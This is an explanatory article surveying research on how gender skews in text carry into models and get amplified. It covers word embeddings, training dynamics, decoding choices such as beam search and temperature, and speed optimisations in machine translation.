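With eight male and eight female names, the embedding's effect size was 1.81 out of a possible 2, with male names closer to career words. The psychological test had given an effect size of 0.72 with 38,797 people. The two figures are on different scales, since the first is relative to the variation among names and the second is relative to the variation in people's responses. They therefore don't show that the embedding more than doubled a human bias, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing them.

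For occupations, they used a variant that gives each word its own score:

score(w) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / SD of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

Here *A* contains eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and *B* contains their male counterparts. If "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the female words and 0.25 with the male words, and the standard deviation is 0.10, its score is 1.5.

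The embedding was trained on 840 billion words of web text. Its gender-association scores for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US employment figures. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) For 50 first names that both women and men use, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who are women. The embedding was trained only on which words appear near each other, not on employment or census tables. The published version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, describes such patterns as "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

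The pattern does not depend on one collection of text or one training method. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different measure of gender to rank occupations in the same web embedding and in the Google News one, and the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

### A century of employment

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. In the Google News embedding, gender scores for occupations had a correlation of about 0.71 with women's share of employment in 2015 (r² = 0.499). This is lower than the other study's 0.90, but the two studies used different embeddings, occupations and measures.

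The historical comparison used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American English books and other texts. The scores correlated with employment in every decade, with an r² of at least 0.123, or a correlation of about 0.35. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, occupations moved closer to female words on average as more women entered them. However, in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to male words, which shows a shift towards men across all occupations in addition to the differences between them.

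The associations of words such as "intelligent" and "logical" also moved towards women from the 1960s onwards, at a rate that would have made them neutral shortly after 2020. Words about physical appearance showed no significant change. A training set that mixes recent text with old books will therefore mix the associations of different periods, and may lag behind the current workforce.

The strength of gender stereotypes in text also varies by language. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. It measured how closely male words were associated with careers, mathematics and science, and found stronger associations in more economically developed and individualistic countries. The skew a model inherits may therefore depend on which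 languages it learned from.

Garg and colleagues also compared their scores with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. The ratings predicted the embedding scores better than employment did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. When people rated a job as more female than its workforce would suggest, its embedding score tended to be skewed the same way. An embedding therefore contains stereotypes as well as facts about employment. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that everyday language is more biased than the workforce. That is plausible, but these comparisons cannot rule out that training also added bias.

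Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that using embeddings "often tends to amplify" biases. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that methods like theirs substantially amplify the signal in raw co-occurrence, and they refer to pilot work in which raw counts gave weaker results. But removing noise can make a signal clearer without widening the gap between nurses and engineers.

Correlations cannot show whether a model amplifies the skew in its training text, because they would stay the same if an embedding doubled every occupation's distance from the average. There is also no standard way to convert a cosine into a gender share, so researchers cannot simply subtract the skew in the text from the skew in the embedding. These studies are good evidence that a model can learn social facts and stereotypes from text alone, but they do not show that it amplifies them.

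### Following gender through training

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) examined when a model learns these associations. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next word in about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It went through the text 40 times, and the researchers saved copies along the way. They repeated the training from three random starting points.

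The model learned quite early in training which words are gendered. For each saved copy of the model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish male from female words, such as "son" and "daughter", by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. The classifier was right about 85% of the time after one pass through the text and 93% after three. Most of the information about gender gradually became concentrated in a single number in each word's embedding. After four passes, a classifier using only that number was right about 90% of the time.

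That number mainly separated female words from all the others, while information about male words was spread across the rest of the list. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that such models treat masculine as the default and prefer a feminine word only after explicit evidence for one. One would expect this if writers mark women's gender more often than men's.

The researchers then followed 54 occupations, which moved apart along the gender direction fastest during the first half of the first pass. The best predictor of their scores changed over time. At first it was how often a word occurred. "Nurse" appears 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times, and "nurse" became associated with women sooner, although both ended up strongly female. The researchers suspect that frequency is part of the reason, but "nurse" was also more closely associated with female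 words in the text.

Later in the first pass, frequency mattered less and co-occurrence mattered more. The researchers measured co-occurrence by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding *x* and *y* within 35 words of each other. PMI is positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance. An occupation's PMI with male words minus its PMI with female words became a better predictor than either one alone. Around the same time, the correlation between the model's scores and American employment figures began to rise. It reached about 0.40 by the third pass and stayed there.

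In the text, the same difference in PMI had a correlation of only 0.33 with employment, so the model's scores matched the workforce slightly better than the co-occurrence counts did. This isn't evidence of amplification, because the model learned about employment only from the text and must have used patterns that PMI misses, such as word order or indirect connections between words. With only 54 occupations, the better match could also be due to chance.

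The associations also affected how the model processed whole sentences. In sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", the researchers replaced the occupation with "man" or "woman" and checked which version the model represented as more similar to the original. The results correlated at about 0.6 with the gender scores of the occupations' embeddings. When they removed the gender information from the embeddings, the bias in these comparisons fell, which indicates that the embeddings were part of the cause.

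Today's models have a different design and train on far more text, so the timing could well differ. Van der Wal and colleagues expect large models to get well past the early stages for gender, because gendered words are so common, but perhaps not for biases that depend on rarer words. They found a correlation of 0.40 with employment, while Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found 0.90. More text may also explain part of this gap, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a web embedding trained on over 9,000 times as many words.

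### A skew that the workforce does not have

It is hard to tell how much of the occupational gender skew in text is distortion, because the workforce is skewed too. Age is a clearer case, because American census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Yet Guilbeault and colleagues found in 2025 that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the women were in fact younger than the men, by an average of 6.5 years in pictures on IMDb, a film and television database, and 3.3 years in those on Wikipedia.

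The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers scored 3,495 social categories in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two scores correlated at 0.87, so the more male a category scored, the older it tended to score. Eight other models, with different training data and methods, showed a similar pattern. This suggests the association comes from online text in general rather than a quirk of one training procedure.

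The researchers also tested ChatGPT in June 2024, using GPT-4o mini. They asked it to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the résumés with female names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT then rated the résumés, it gave higher scores to older applicants, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

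Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification by ChatGPT. However, the 1.6-year gap is an amplification only if the gap between the ages of women and men in the training text is smaller, and they did not compare the two. They compared the résumés for female names with those for male names, and both with résumés from prompts that gave no name.

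## Why picking the likeliest answer exaggerates a skew

A model can learn the proportions in its training text perfectly and still produce more skewed text because of how it picks words. Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences, each about a person whose gender the source doesn't indicate. Of these people, 660 are women and 340 are men, and the model gives "she" a probability of 66% each time. The system can either write the likelier pronoun every time or sample, choosing pronouns at random according to their probabilities.

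| | Always the likelier pronoun | Sampling (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with "she" | 1,000 | 660 |
| Women translated as "he" | 0 | 224 |
| Men translated as "she" | 340 | 224 |
| Correct pronouns | 66% | 55% |

Sampling is right only when the random draw matches the person's gender, which happens about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Always writing "she" is right 66% of the time, and no rule can do better without more information, so developers often build systems to pick the likelier answer. But the output is then 100% female, and every mistake affects a man. Sampling makes more mistakes but splits them equally between women and men.

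### Adding evidence

Real sentences and pictures often contain clues about gender, and these reduce the problem. Suppose a single number *x* summarises the clues. For women, *x* follows a normal (bell) curve centred at *m*, and for men, one centred at −*m*. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so a larger *m* means the clues separate the groups better. Women are still 66% of the people.

At any value of *x*, the women's curve is e^(2mx) times as high as the men's. Multiplying this by the odds before seeing any evidence gives

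odds that the person is a woman = (0.66 / 0.34) × e^(2mx)

The most accurate classifier answers "woman" whenever these odds are above 1, which happens when

x > −ln(0.66 / 0.34) / (2m) ≈ −0.33 / m

With equal numbers of women and men, the threshold would be 0. Here it moves into the men's side, and it moves further when *m* is small. If Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below *z*, the share of people the classifier labels as women is

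0.66 Φ(m + 0.33/m) + 0.34 Φ(−m + 0.33/m)

| *m* | Threshold | Everyone labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.33 | 91% | 86% | 67% |
| 0.5 | −0.66 | 77% | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 69% | 25% | 85% |
| 2 | −0.17 | 66% | 3% | 98% |

Amplification is therefore largest where the evidence is weakest. At *m* = 0.25, a person with *x* = −1 has clues that point towards a man, but the probability of a woman is still 54%, so the classifier labels the person a woman. At *m* = 2, the clues almost always outweigh the difference in numbers. Sampling from the same probabilities would label 66% of people as women at every value of *m*. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this result and showed that removing this kind of amplification makes the classifier less accurate.

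At *m* = 0.35, the classifier would answer "woman" 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise, from 66% to 84%, when software labelled pictures of cooks. An increase of this size can therefore happen without any error in learning. The match does not prove that this happened in their software, which could also have learned the wrong probabilities.

### Temperature

Between sampling and always choosing the likelier word, there is a continuous range, which temperature controls. For a choice between two words with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, a temperature of *T* raises the odds to the power 1/T:

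new odds = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/T)

Odds of 66:34 are about 1.94. Setting *T* = 0.5 squares the odds to about 3.77, which raises the probability of "she" from 66% to 79%. The probability is 93% at *T* = 0.25 and approaches 100% as *T* approaches 0, where sampling becomes greedy search. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, and at *T* = 2 the probability falls to 58%.

An even split stays even at any temperature. At *T* = 0.5, an occupation with 66% "she" rises to 79%, while one with 34% falls to 21%. Lowering the temperature therefore widens the gap between occupations, but the overall share of women may barely change if as many occupations lean one way as the other.

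Many systems also exclude unlikely words. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes one method, nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value. If that value is 90% and "he" alone has a probability of 92%, the system will never write "she".

### Beam search and the commoner pronoun

Translation systems have traditionally looked for the most probable whole sentence. There are too many possible sentences to check, so beam search keeps a small number of partial translations, such as four. At each step, it extends each one with possible next words, multiplies its probability by the probability of the new word, and keeps the four most probable results. When the translations are complete, it outputs the most probable one. Beam search that keeps only one partial translation is called greedy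 search.

The most probable sentence can contain the less probable gender. Suppose a model is choosing among three translations. Two use "she" and have probabilities of 30% and 25%, while the third uses "he" and has a probability of 45%. "She" is more likely overall, at 55%, but the most probable single translation uses "he".

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, showed that a single translation can represent a model's probabilities poorly. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in a held-out set. On average, the different translations in each set of samples together covered only 16% to 58% of the probability, depending on the languages. The samples were fairly similar to human translations in length and word frequencies, while the beam-search translations were usually too short and had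 word frequencies further from those in the training data. Eikema and Aziz did not examine gender, but their results suggest that some distortions come from the search rather than from what the model has learned.

In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this for pronouns. They machine-translated German into English and measured recall, the proportion of a pronoun's uses in human translations that the system also produced.

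| | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of "she" | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Recall of "her" | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Beam search had higher recall for male pronouns than sampling did. It also replaced "she" and "her" with male pronouns more often, and never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

However, the two columns come from models with different amounts of training. Switching from sampling to a deterministic method such as beam search raised the fully trained model's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations, by about 14 points. To compare the methods at the same score of 16.2, the researchers stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data. That model had little chance to learn when to use less common words such as "she", so some of the difference in recall could come from the short training. It would have been fairer to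 sample from the briefly trained model as well.

Their other experiments avoid this problem because they used fully trained models and changed only the temperature or the beam width. In translation from German and French to English, male pronouns were more common in the training data, and beam search increased their share of the output. In translation from English to German, the bias was towards female pronouns. The researchers counted "sie" as female and "er" as male, and the share of "sie" rose as they lowered the temperature or used beam search.

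"Sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", which is why it was the more common pronoun in the German data. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the translations mentioned more women. But it is good evidence that beam search favoured the more common form, whichever gender it was, because a procedure with a built-in bias towards men would have favoured "er" in both directions.

Beam search can also discard a better answer that the model has already generated. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) found in *First the Worst* that translations with the correct gender were often lower in the beam's list of candidates.

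### Tests on recent language models

Chatbots usually sample their answers rather than always picking the likeliest, so their skew may also depend on temperature and similar settings. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that these settings significantly changed measures of fairness between demographic groups. Settings that made the text more varied also produced more text with negative sentiment.

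Most tests from 2026 have found smaller effects on gender:

- Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 23,800 stories about talking animals. Overall, 40.6% of the stories had a male main character and 2.2% a female one, and the temperature made no significant difference.
- *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) tested which sex four chatbots assigned to patients in medical cases. ChatGPT chose "female" in 70% of cases and Gemini in 36%, and temperatures from 0.2 to 1 had almost no effect on the overall figures.
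- *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports modest changes in pronouns between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In prompts without an earlier pronoun, its choices matched cultural stereotypes less closely at the higher temperature, as the temperature rule would suggest.
- *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with men or women, found little effect for most models. The exception was a small DeepSeek model that gave "man" and "woman" nearly equal probabilities, because a very low temperature turned these near-ties into a clear preference.

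Decoding settings also had only a small effect in OLMo, the model that Thaler and colleagues compared with its training text.

These results do not contradict the temperature rule, partly because some of the temperature ranges were narrow. Most of the animal stories used temperatures between 0.75 and 1.25, and over that range the rule would only raise a 66% share to 71% or lower it to 63%. An overall average can also hide larger changes that cancel out. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to write stories about people in various occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of the stories at a temperature of 1 and in 81.7% with greedy search, but the shares for individual occupations could have changed more.

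Another possible reason is that the models' probabilities are already close to 0 or 100%, so changing the temperature has little effect. At a temperature of 0.5, all four chatbots in the medical study labelled every cardiology and urology patient male.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. On some tasks of this kind, the model favored one answer so strongly that a 70:30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

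So sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces a 66% share only if the model's probabilities contain that share. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot's random draws may not reflect everything it has learned about a distribution, though the problem was milder in base models. They did not study pronouns, and following an instruction about percentages is a different task from writing a story.

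A similar problem occurs in translation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations of each test sentence. In one sentence, a mechanic "called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", and the OPUS-MT systems produced only masculine words for "mechanic" in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. The sampling method excludes very unlikely words, so the feminine forms may have had a small probability, but beam search was clearly not the only cause of the masculine output.

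### Separating the model from the sampler

The most informative recent test is Che and colleagues' main experiment, because it uses the model's own probabilities as the baseline. They studied LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, LLaDA's default procedure draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities, and leaves the other blanks for later. If "he" has a probability of 70% and "she" has 30%, "she" is less likely to be drawn and, when drawn, less likely to be kept. This second disadvantage adds to any effect of temperature. The researchers estimate that in LLaDA it reduces a 40% option to 22%.

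They prompted the models for short stories about people in 60 occupations. Before the models wrote anything, they recorded the probability that the first gendered pronoun would be female. They then compared the log odds of this probability with the log odds of a female main character in the finished stories. A slope of 1 means the stories follow the model's probabilities, and a higher slope means they exaggerate the differences between occupations. For a single choice between two words, a temperature of 0.5 would give a slope of 2.

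| Procedure | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.17 | 3.48 |
| Keep the most probable of the drawn words | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Choose which blanks to fill without considering the drawn words | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| As above, but at a temperature of 1, one word at a time, with no words excluded | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The second and third rows use a temperature of 0.5 and nucleus sampling. Each model's weights are the same in every row, so the differences come from the output procedure alone. This is strong evidence that decoding can amplify a skew. The nearly exact sampling in the last row does not amplify it, but the text it produced was often unusable. At least three quarters of LLaDA's stories in that row contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, which shows why developers choose lower temperatures.

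Raising the temperature to 1 did not solve the problem for LLaDA's default procedure either. Its slope was still 1.73 because the procedure kept rejecting the less likely words.

LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but its default procedure made the manager female in only 21% of stories. Majority amplification does not explain this result, because favouring the likelier option should have pushed the share above 66%. The reversal seems to come from the order in which LLaDA fills in the blanks. It starts with its highest-confidence words, which can make a male character more likely before it fills in the first pronoun.

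To test this, the researchers stopped the stories just before the first gendered word and then had the model fill in the remaining words in random order. Among prompts for which the model had initially given women and men similar probabilities, 69% of the main characters were men when LLaDA had filled in its most confident words first, compared with 49% when it had used a random order from the start. Filling in the most confident words first therefore shifted the stories towards men as well as widening the spread between occupations.

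### Is this a biased algorithm?

The extra skew is algorithmic bias because it comes from the output procedure, not the data. The procedure can still be sensible. If there is a 34% chance of rain every day, a forecaster who must answer "rain" or "no rain" will be right most often by always answering "no rain". Over a year, however, the forecaster will predict no rainy days, even though about 34% of days can be expected to have rain.

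Whether picking the likeliest answer is justified depends on what the output is for. If a translation is about a real person, guessing the likelier gender gets more pronouns right than sampling does, although all the mistakes affect people of the other gender. If the engineer is a fictional character whose gender nobody has specified, there is no correct answer, so the rule can't improve accuracy and is much harder to justify.

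Sampling also has drawbacks. An engineer could be a woman in one translation of a document and a man in the next, and sampling every word makes the rest of the text worse. But a system can sample the pronoun without sampling every other word. When Che and colleagues drew the first pronoun from the model's own probabilities and used the usual procedure for the rest, the slopes fell to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, and the stories became more fluent.

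Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that when the source is ambiguous, a system should ask for clarification or offer several translations rather than commit to one answer. They also want masculine and feminine forms to have equal probabilities in such cases. Sampling in proportion to a skewed model's probabilities would not meet this standard.

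## What training and model compression add

Picking the most likely answer can exaggerate a skew even when a model has learned the right probabilities. Training can also add to the skew by making the probabilities wrong. If 66% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, the model's probabilities for "woman" should average about 66% across similar pictures of cooks, because the usual training objective penalises any other average. A higher average would mean that training had added to the skew before the model chose any answer.

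### Skewed probabilities

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, checked this on imSitu, the labelled picture collection on which Zhao and colleagues had measured amplification. For each activity, they added up the probabilities the model gave to a man doing it across all the test pictures, then divided by the total for men and women combined. A picture with a 55% probability of a woman cooking and a 45% probability of a man cooking then counts partly towards each, whereas a count of top answers assigns the whole picture to women.

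The probabilities were on average 3.2 percentage points more skewed than the training data, and the top answers were 9.7 points more skewed. So about a third of the amplification was already in the probabilities, and the rest came from having to choose one answer. The probabilities differed from the training share by more than 5 points in either direction for 109 activities, about half of the total. The top answers differed by that much for 173 activities.

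Jia and colleagues then corrected the probabilities without retraining the model. Their method searches for the probabilities closest to the model's own that keep every activity's gender share near its training share. This slightly lowers the probability of the over-predicted gender in each picture. Mean amplification in the probabilities fell from 3.2 points to −0.5, and only 5 activities remained outside the margin. Accuracy went from 23.2% to 23.1%. But the top answers were still 6.7 points more skewed than the training data, close to the 6.5 points expected if choosing an answer and learning the wrong probabilities contributed separately.

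It is still unclear why the probabilities were skewed. Jia and colleagues suspect that overfitting is a main cause. Late in training, the model overfitted by learning details of the training pictures that didn't help with new ones, and its probabilities became more extreme. This explanation is plausible because pushing probabilities towards 0 and 100% has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, but they did not test it separately.

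### Too much weight on weak clues

Leino and colleagues identified one way in which training can produce a skew. For a classifier that answers 1 or 0, they define bias amplification as

B = average of [h(x) − y]

where h(x) is the classifier's answer and y is the correct one. This is the share of people it labels "1" minus the true share. A single training set could produce a difference by chance, so they say that a learning procedure has *systematic bias* only if B differs from zero on average over many training sets from the same source.

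Some systematic bias is unavoidable without losing accuracy, because it comes from choosing the likelier answer when the evidence is weak. The other kind comes from the learning procedure. Leino and colleagues studied it in logistic regression, which multiplies each clue by a weight, adds up the results and answers "1" if the total is above a threshold. For independent clues that vary equally in both groups, the ideal weight is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the clue's variance, so noisy clues should count for little. The problem then develops as follows:

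1. The data contain many weak clues, and most of them point towards the same answer.
2. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, gives the weak clues too much weight.
3. The excess for any one clue is tiny, but the excesses add up because the clues point the same way.
4. The classifier gives that answer too often, even if both groups are the same size.

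Suppose a program has to guess gender from text about equal numbers of women and men. Each gender has one strong clue, which averages 1 for that gender and 0 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Another 256 weak clues average 1 for women and 0 for men, but have a standard deviation of 10. The ideal weight for each weak clue is 1/100, or 0.01. In the right-hand column, training has set each of these weights to 0.03 and left everything else at its ideal value.

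| | Ideal weights | Weak clues overweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled "woman" | 14% | 32% |
| Women labelled "man" | 14% | 7% |
| Everyone labelled "woman" | 50% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% |

The noise in the weak clues now often outweighs the strong clues, and many men end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy falls too, so correcting this kind of bias should improve the classifier.

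In experiments with artificial data, Leino and colleagues found that the bias grew with the number of weak clues and shrank as the training set increased from 100 to 1,000 examples. With 1,000 weak clues and two groups of equal size, the classifier gave the favoured answer 24.1 points too often.

Their most successful remedy keeps the clues with the most influence in each direction and discards the rest. It searches for how many clues to keep in each direction to reduce the bias most without lowering accuracy on the training data. On a medical data set about prostate cancer, the bias fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. In a deep network that predicted whether people had labelled celebrities' photos "attractive", the bias fell from 7.7 to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly. But on the artificial data, which the researchers had built to show the mechanism,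 the remedy reduced the bias only from 24.1 to 23.6 points. Its success elsewhere therefore does not firmly prove that overweighted weak clues caused the bias.

None of these tests involved gendered language, but text does contain many weak clues. For example, hundreds of words might each be slightly more common in biographies of men. Large language models are trained on far more than 1,000 examples, so the effect should be small for common words. It could be larger for rare occupations, which may appear in only a few sentences of the training data.

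### When an occupation is easier to recognise than a person's gender

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used artificial biases to control the skew exactly. They took datasets of small images, such as CIFAR-100, and randomly assigned half of the object types to a "positive" class and the rest to a "negative" class. They then created two groups by inverting the colours of some images, with a probability of 0.5 + ε for negative images and 0.5 − ε for positive ones. At ε = 0.3, for example, 80% of the negative images and 20% of the positive ones are inverted. Inversion therefore helps predict the class, although it has nothing to do with the object.

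They trained networks to predict the class and measured amplification from group to class with Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure.

| What varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Skew in the data | Zero without a skew. It generally grew with the skew, but fell when the skew was close to its maximum |
| Capacity (depth, width and strength of regularisation) | Lowest at a middle level, and higher for both very limited and very flexible networks |
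| Amount of training data | Lower with very little data, highest in between, and lower again with more |
| Overconfidence | Only a weak link. The two rose together in high-capacity networks but moved in opposite directions in low-capacity ones |
| Training time | Highest early on, then falling, with a slight rise near the end |

Accuracy did not reliably predict amplification either. During training, amplification mostly fell as accuracy rose. But accuracy kept rising with model depth and width, even after amplification had begun to increase again. The regularisation setting that gave the best accuracy also differed from the one that gave the least amplification.

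Hall and colleagues attribute much of this to how easy the inversion is to detect. A network trained to detect it was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100, and recognising the objects is much harder. Early in training, using the inversion is the quickest way to reduce errors, so the networks soon did well on pictures that followed the pattern and poorly on the exceptions, which they learned only gradually. A small network may never learn much beyond the inversion.

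Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the object was only a hint. Early in training, the networks now reduced the skew, because the correct answer was easier to see than the hint. In the second, each picture blended two images, one showing the class and one showing the group. The networks reduced the skew when the group image was faint and amplified it when the group image was much clearer than the class image.

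When a language model chooses a pronoun, the pronoun's gender corresponds to the class and the occupation to the group. The occupation is usually a single nearby word. Evidence about the actual person, such as a first name several sentences earlier or a remark that the nurse is somebody's father, can be much harder to use. If Hall and colleagues' result carries over to text, models should rely too heavily on the occupation in such cases, and less so when "Mr" or "she" is right beside it. Hall and colleagues did not test this and list language modelling as future work.

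Their experiments also measured only the networks' top answers, so they do not show that the networks learned the wrong probabilities. Part of the amplification could come from picking the most likely answer, an effect that grows when a network is too small or too briefly trained to use the better evidence.

### A theory for simple models

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out mathematically how a very simple model treats two groups. The model is ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights that minimise

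average squared error + λ × sum of squared weights

The penalty λ regularises the model by discouraging large weights. The researchers imitate networks of different sizes by first mixing the features into *m* random combinations, then having the model learn one weight for each, so *m* is the size of the model.

One measure of amplification is the observed gap in error between two groups divided by the expected gap, with both gaps measured on new data. The expected gap is the difference when each group has its own model, and the observed gap is the difference when both share one. If separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the expected gap is 0.04. If a shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the observed gap is 0.08 and the ratio is 2.

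The theory has these predictions for groups of equal size:

- *Model size.* In very small models, the ratio is close to 1. If there are more features than training examples, it peaks when the number of weights equals the number of examples, and it stays above 1 in larger models. If the numbers of features and examples are similar, large models can amplify the gap greatly.
- *Regularisation.* A strong penalty keeps the ratio near 1. Weakening it generally increases the gap in models with more weights than examples, and reduces the gap in models with fewer.
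- *Training time.* The theory treats longer training as a weaker penalty, with λ = 1/t after a training time of *t*, so the pattern is the same. In some cases, there is a best moment to stop.

These predictions closely matched simulations with artificial data. The researchers also tried a more realistic network on pictures of red and green digits, after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. The gap in error was large with separate networks but small with a shared network, because the shared network learned from the cleaner red examples. The theory had predicted this reduction.

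The theory predicts a ratio near 1 early in training, when Hall and colleagues found the most amplification, but these results do not necessarily conflict because the two studies use different baselines. Hall and colleagues compared the model's answers with proportions in the data, while Subramonian and colleagues compared a shared model's errors with those of separate models. A gap in errors also does not directly measure gender shares.

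For large language models, the theory is useful mainly as proof that a model's size and training time can change how it treats two groups, even when the data is fixed and the groups are equal in size. It cannot predict the direction or size of the effect in a particular chatbot. Language models learn their own features, and neighbouring words are not independent examples, so it is unclear what numbers of features and examples to put into the formulas. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs often cannot learn even one unit of a standard network, so nonlinear networks could amplify bias in other ways.

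### Making translation faster

Developers also change a model to make it cheaper to run. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, tested what several common shortcuts do to gender. They trained systems to translate from English into Spanish and German, using about 4 million pairs of sentences for each language, and applied these changes:

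- greedy search instead of a beam of five partial translations
- average attention, in which the part of the system that writes the translation (the decoder) gives all the earlier words equal weight instead of learning which ones matter
- a shallow decoder, with two layers instead of six, either with extra layers in the part that reads the source (the encoder) or without them
- quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, here in 8 bits each

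Their test set, SimpleGEN, consists of short sentences that leave no doubt about gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" and "My brother is a nanny." The person's gender matches the stereotype for the job in 1,332 sentences and goes against it in another 1,332. A dictionary of masculine and feminine job titles determines whether a translation is correct. In the table, "matching" and "contrary" give the percentage of correct translations for the two sets, and BLEU measures general translation quality.

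| System | Spanish BLEU | Matching | Contrary | German BLEU | Matching | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.2 | 80.9 | 44.2 | 27.2 | 67.7 | 39.7 |
| Greedy search | 32.7 | 79.5 | 44.9 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 39.2 |
| Average attention | 32.9 | 78.6 | 37.8 | 27.1 | 68.5 | 33.0 |
| Shallow decoder, larger encoder | 32.9 | 77.9 | 38.1 | 27.1 | 67.5 | 32.6 |
| Shallow decoder, same encoder | 32.7 | 77.7 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 35.9 |
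| Quantization | 32.7 | 79.8 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 63.2 | 33.2 |
| Fastest combination | 31.1 | 73.1 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 61.0 | 23.3 |

Even the original systems got the gender wrong in most of the contrary sentences, although the English states it. Greedy search made little difference to those sentences, which is unsurprising because beam search also looks for the most probable translation. Changes to the architecture did more harm. In German, average attention lowered BLEU by only 0.1 and slightly improved gender accuracy in the matching sentences, but lowered it by 6.7 points in the contrary ones. A general loss of quality would have affected both sets, so this system must have relied more on the stereotype.

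The fastest combination used greedy search, average attention, a shallow decoder and quantization, and took about 80% less time. For German, BLEU fell by 9% and the proportion of contrary sentences translated correctly fell by 41%. Relative falls can mislead because the proportion for contrary sentences started much lower. In percentage points, the Spanish system lost nearly as much on matching sentences (7.8) as on contrary ones (9.3). Splitting the sentences by the person's gender makes the difference between the languages clearer.

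| Correct gender, original → fastest | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 88.2 → 82.3 | 74.2 → 70.3 |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 48.1 → 43.4 | 52.3 → 36.7 |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 69.4 → 58.7 | 57.5 → 46.3 |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 41.7 → 29.5 | 31.6 → 14.8 |

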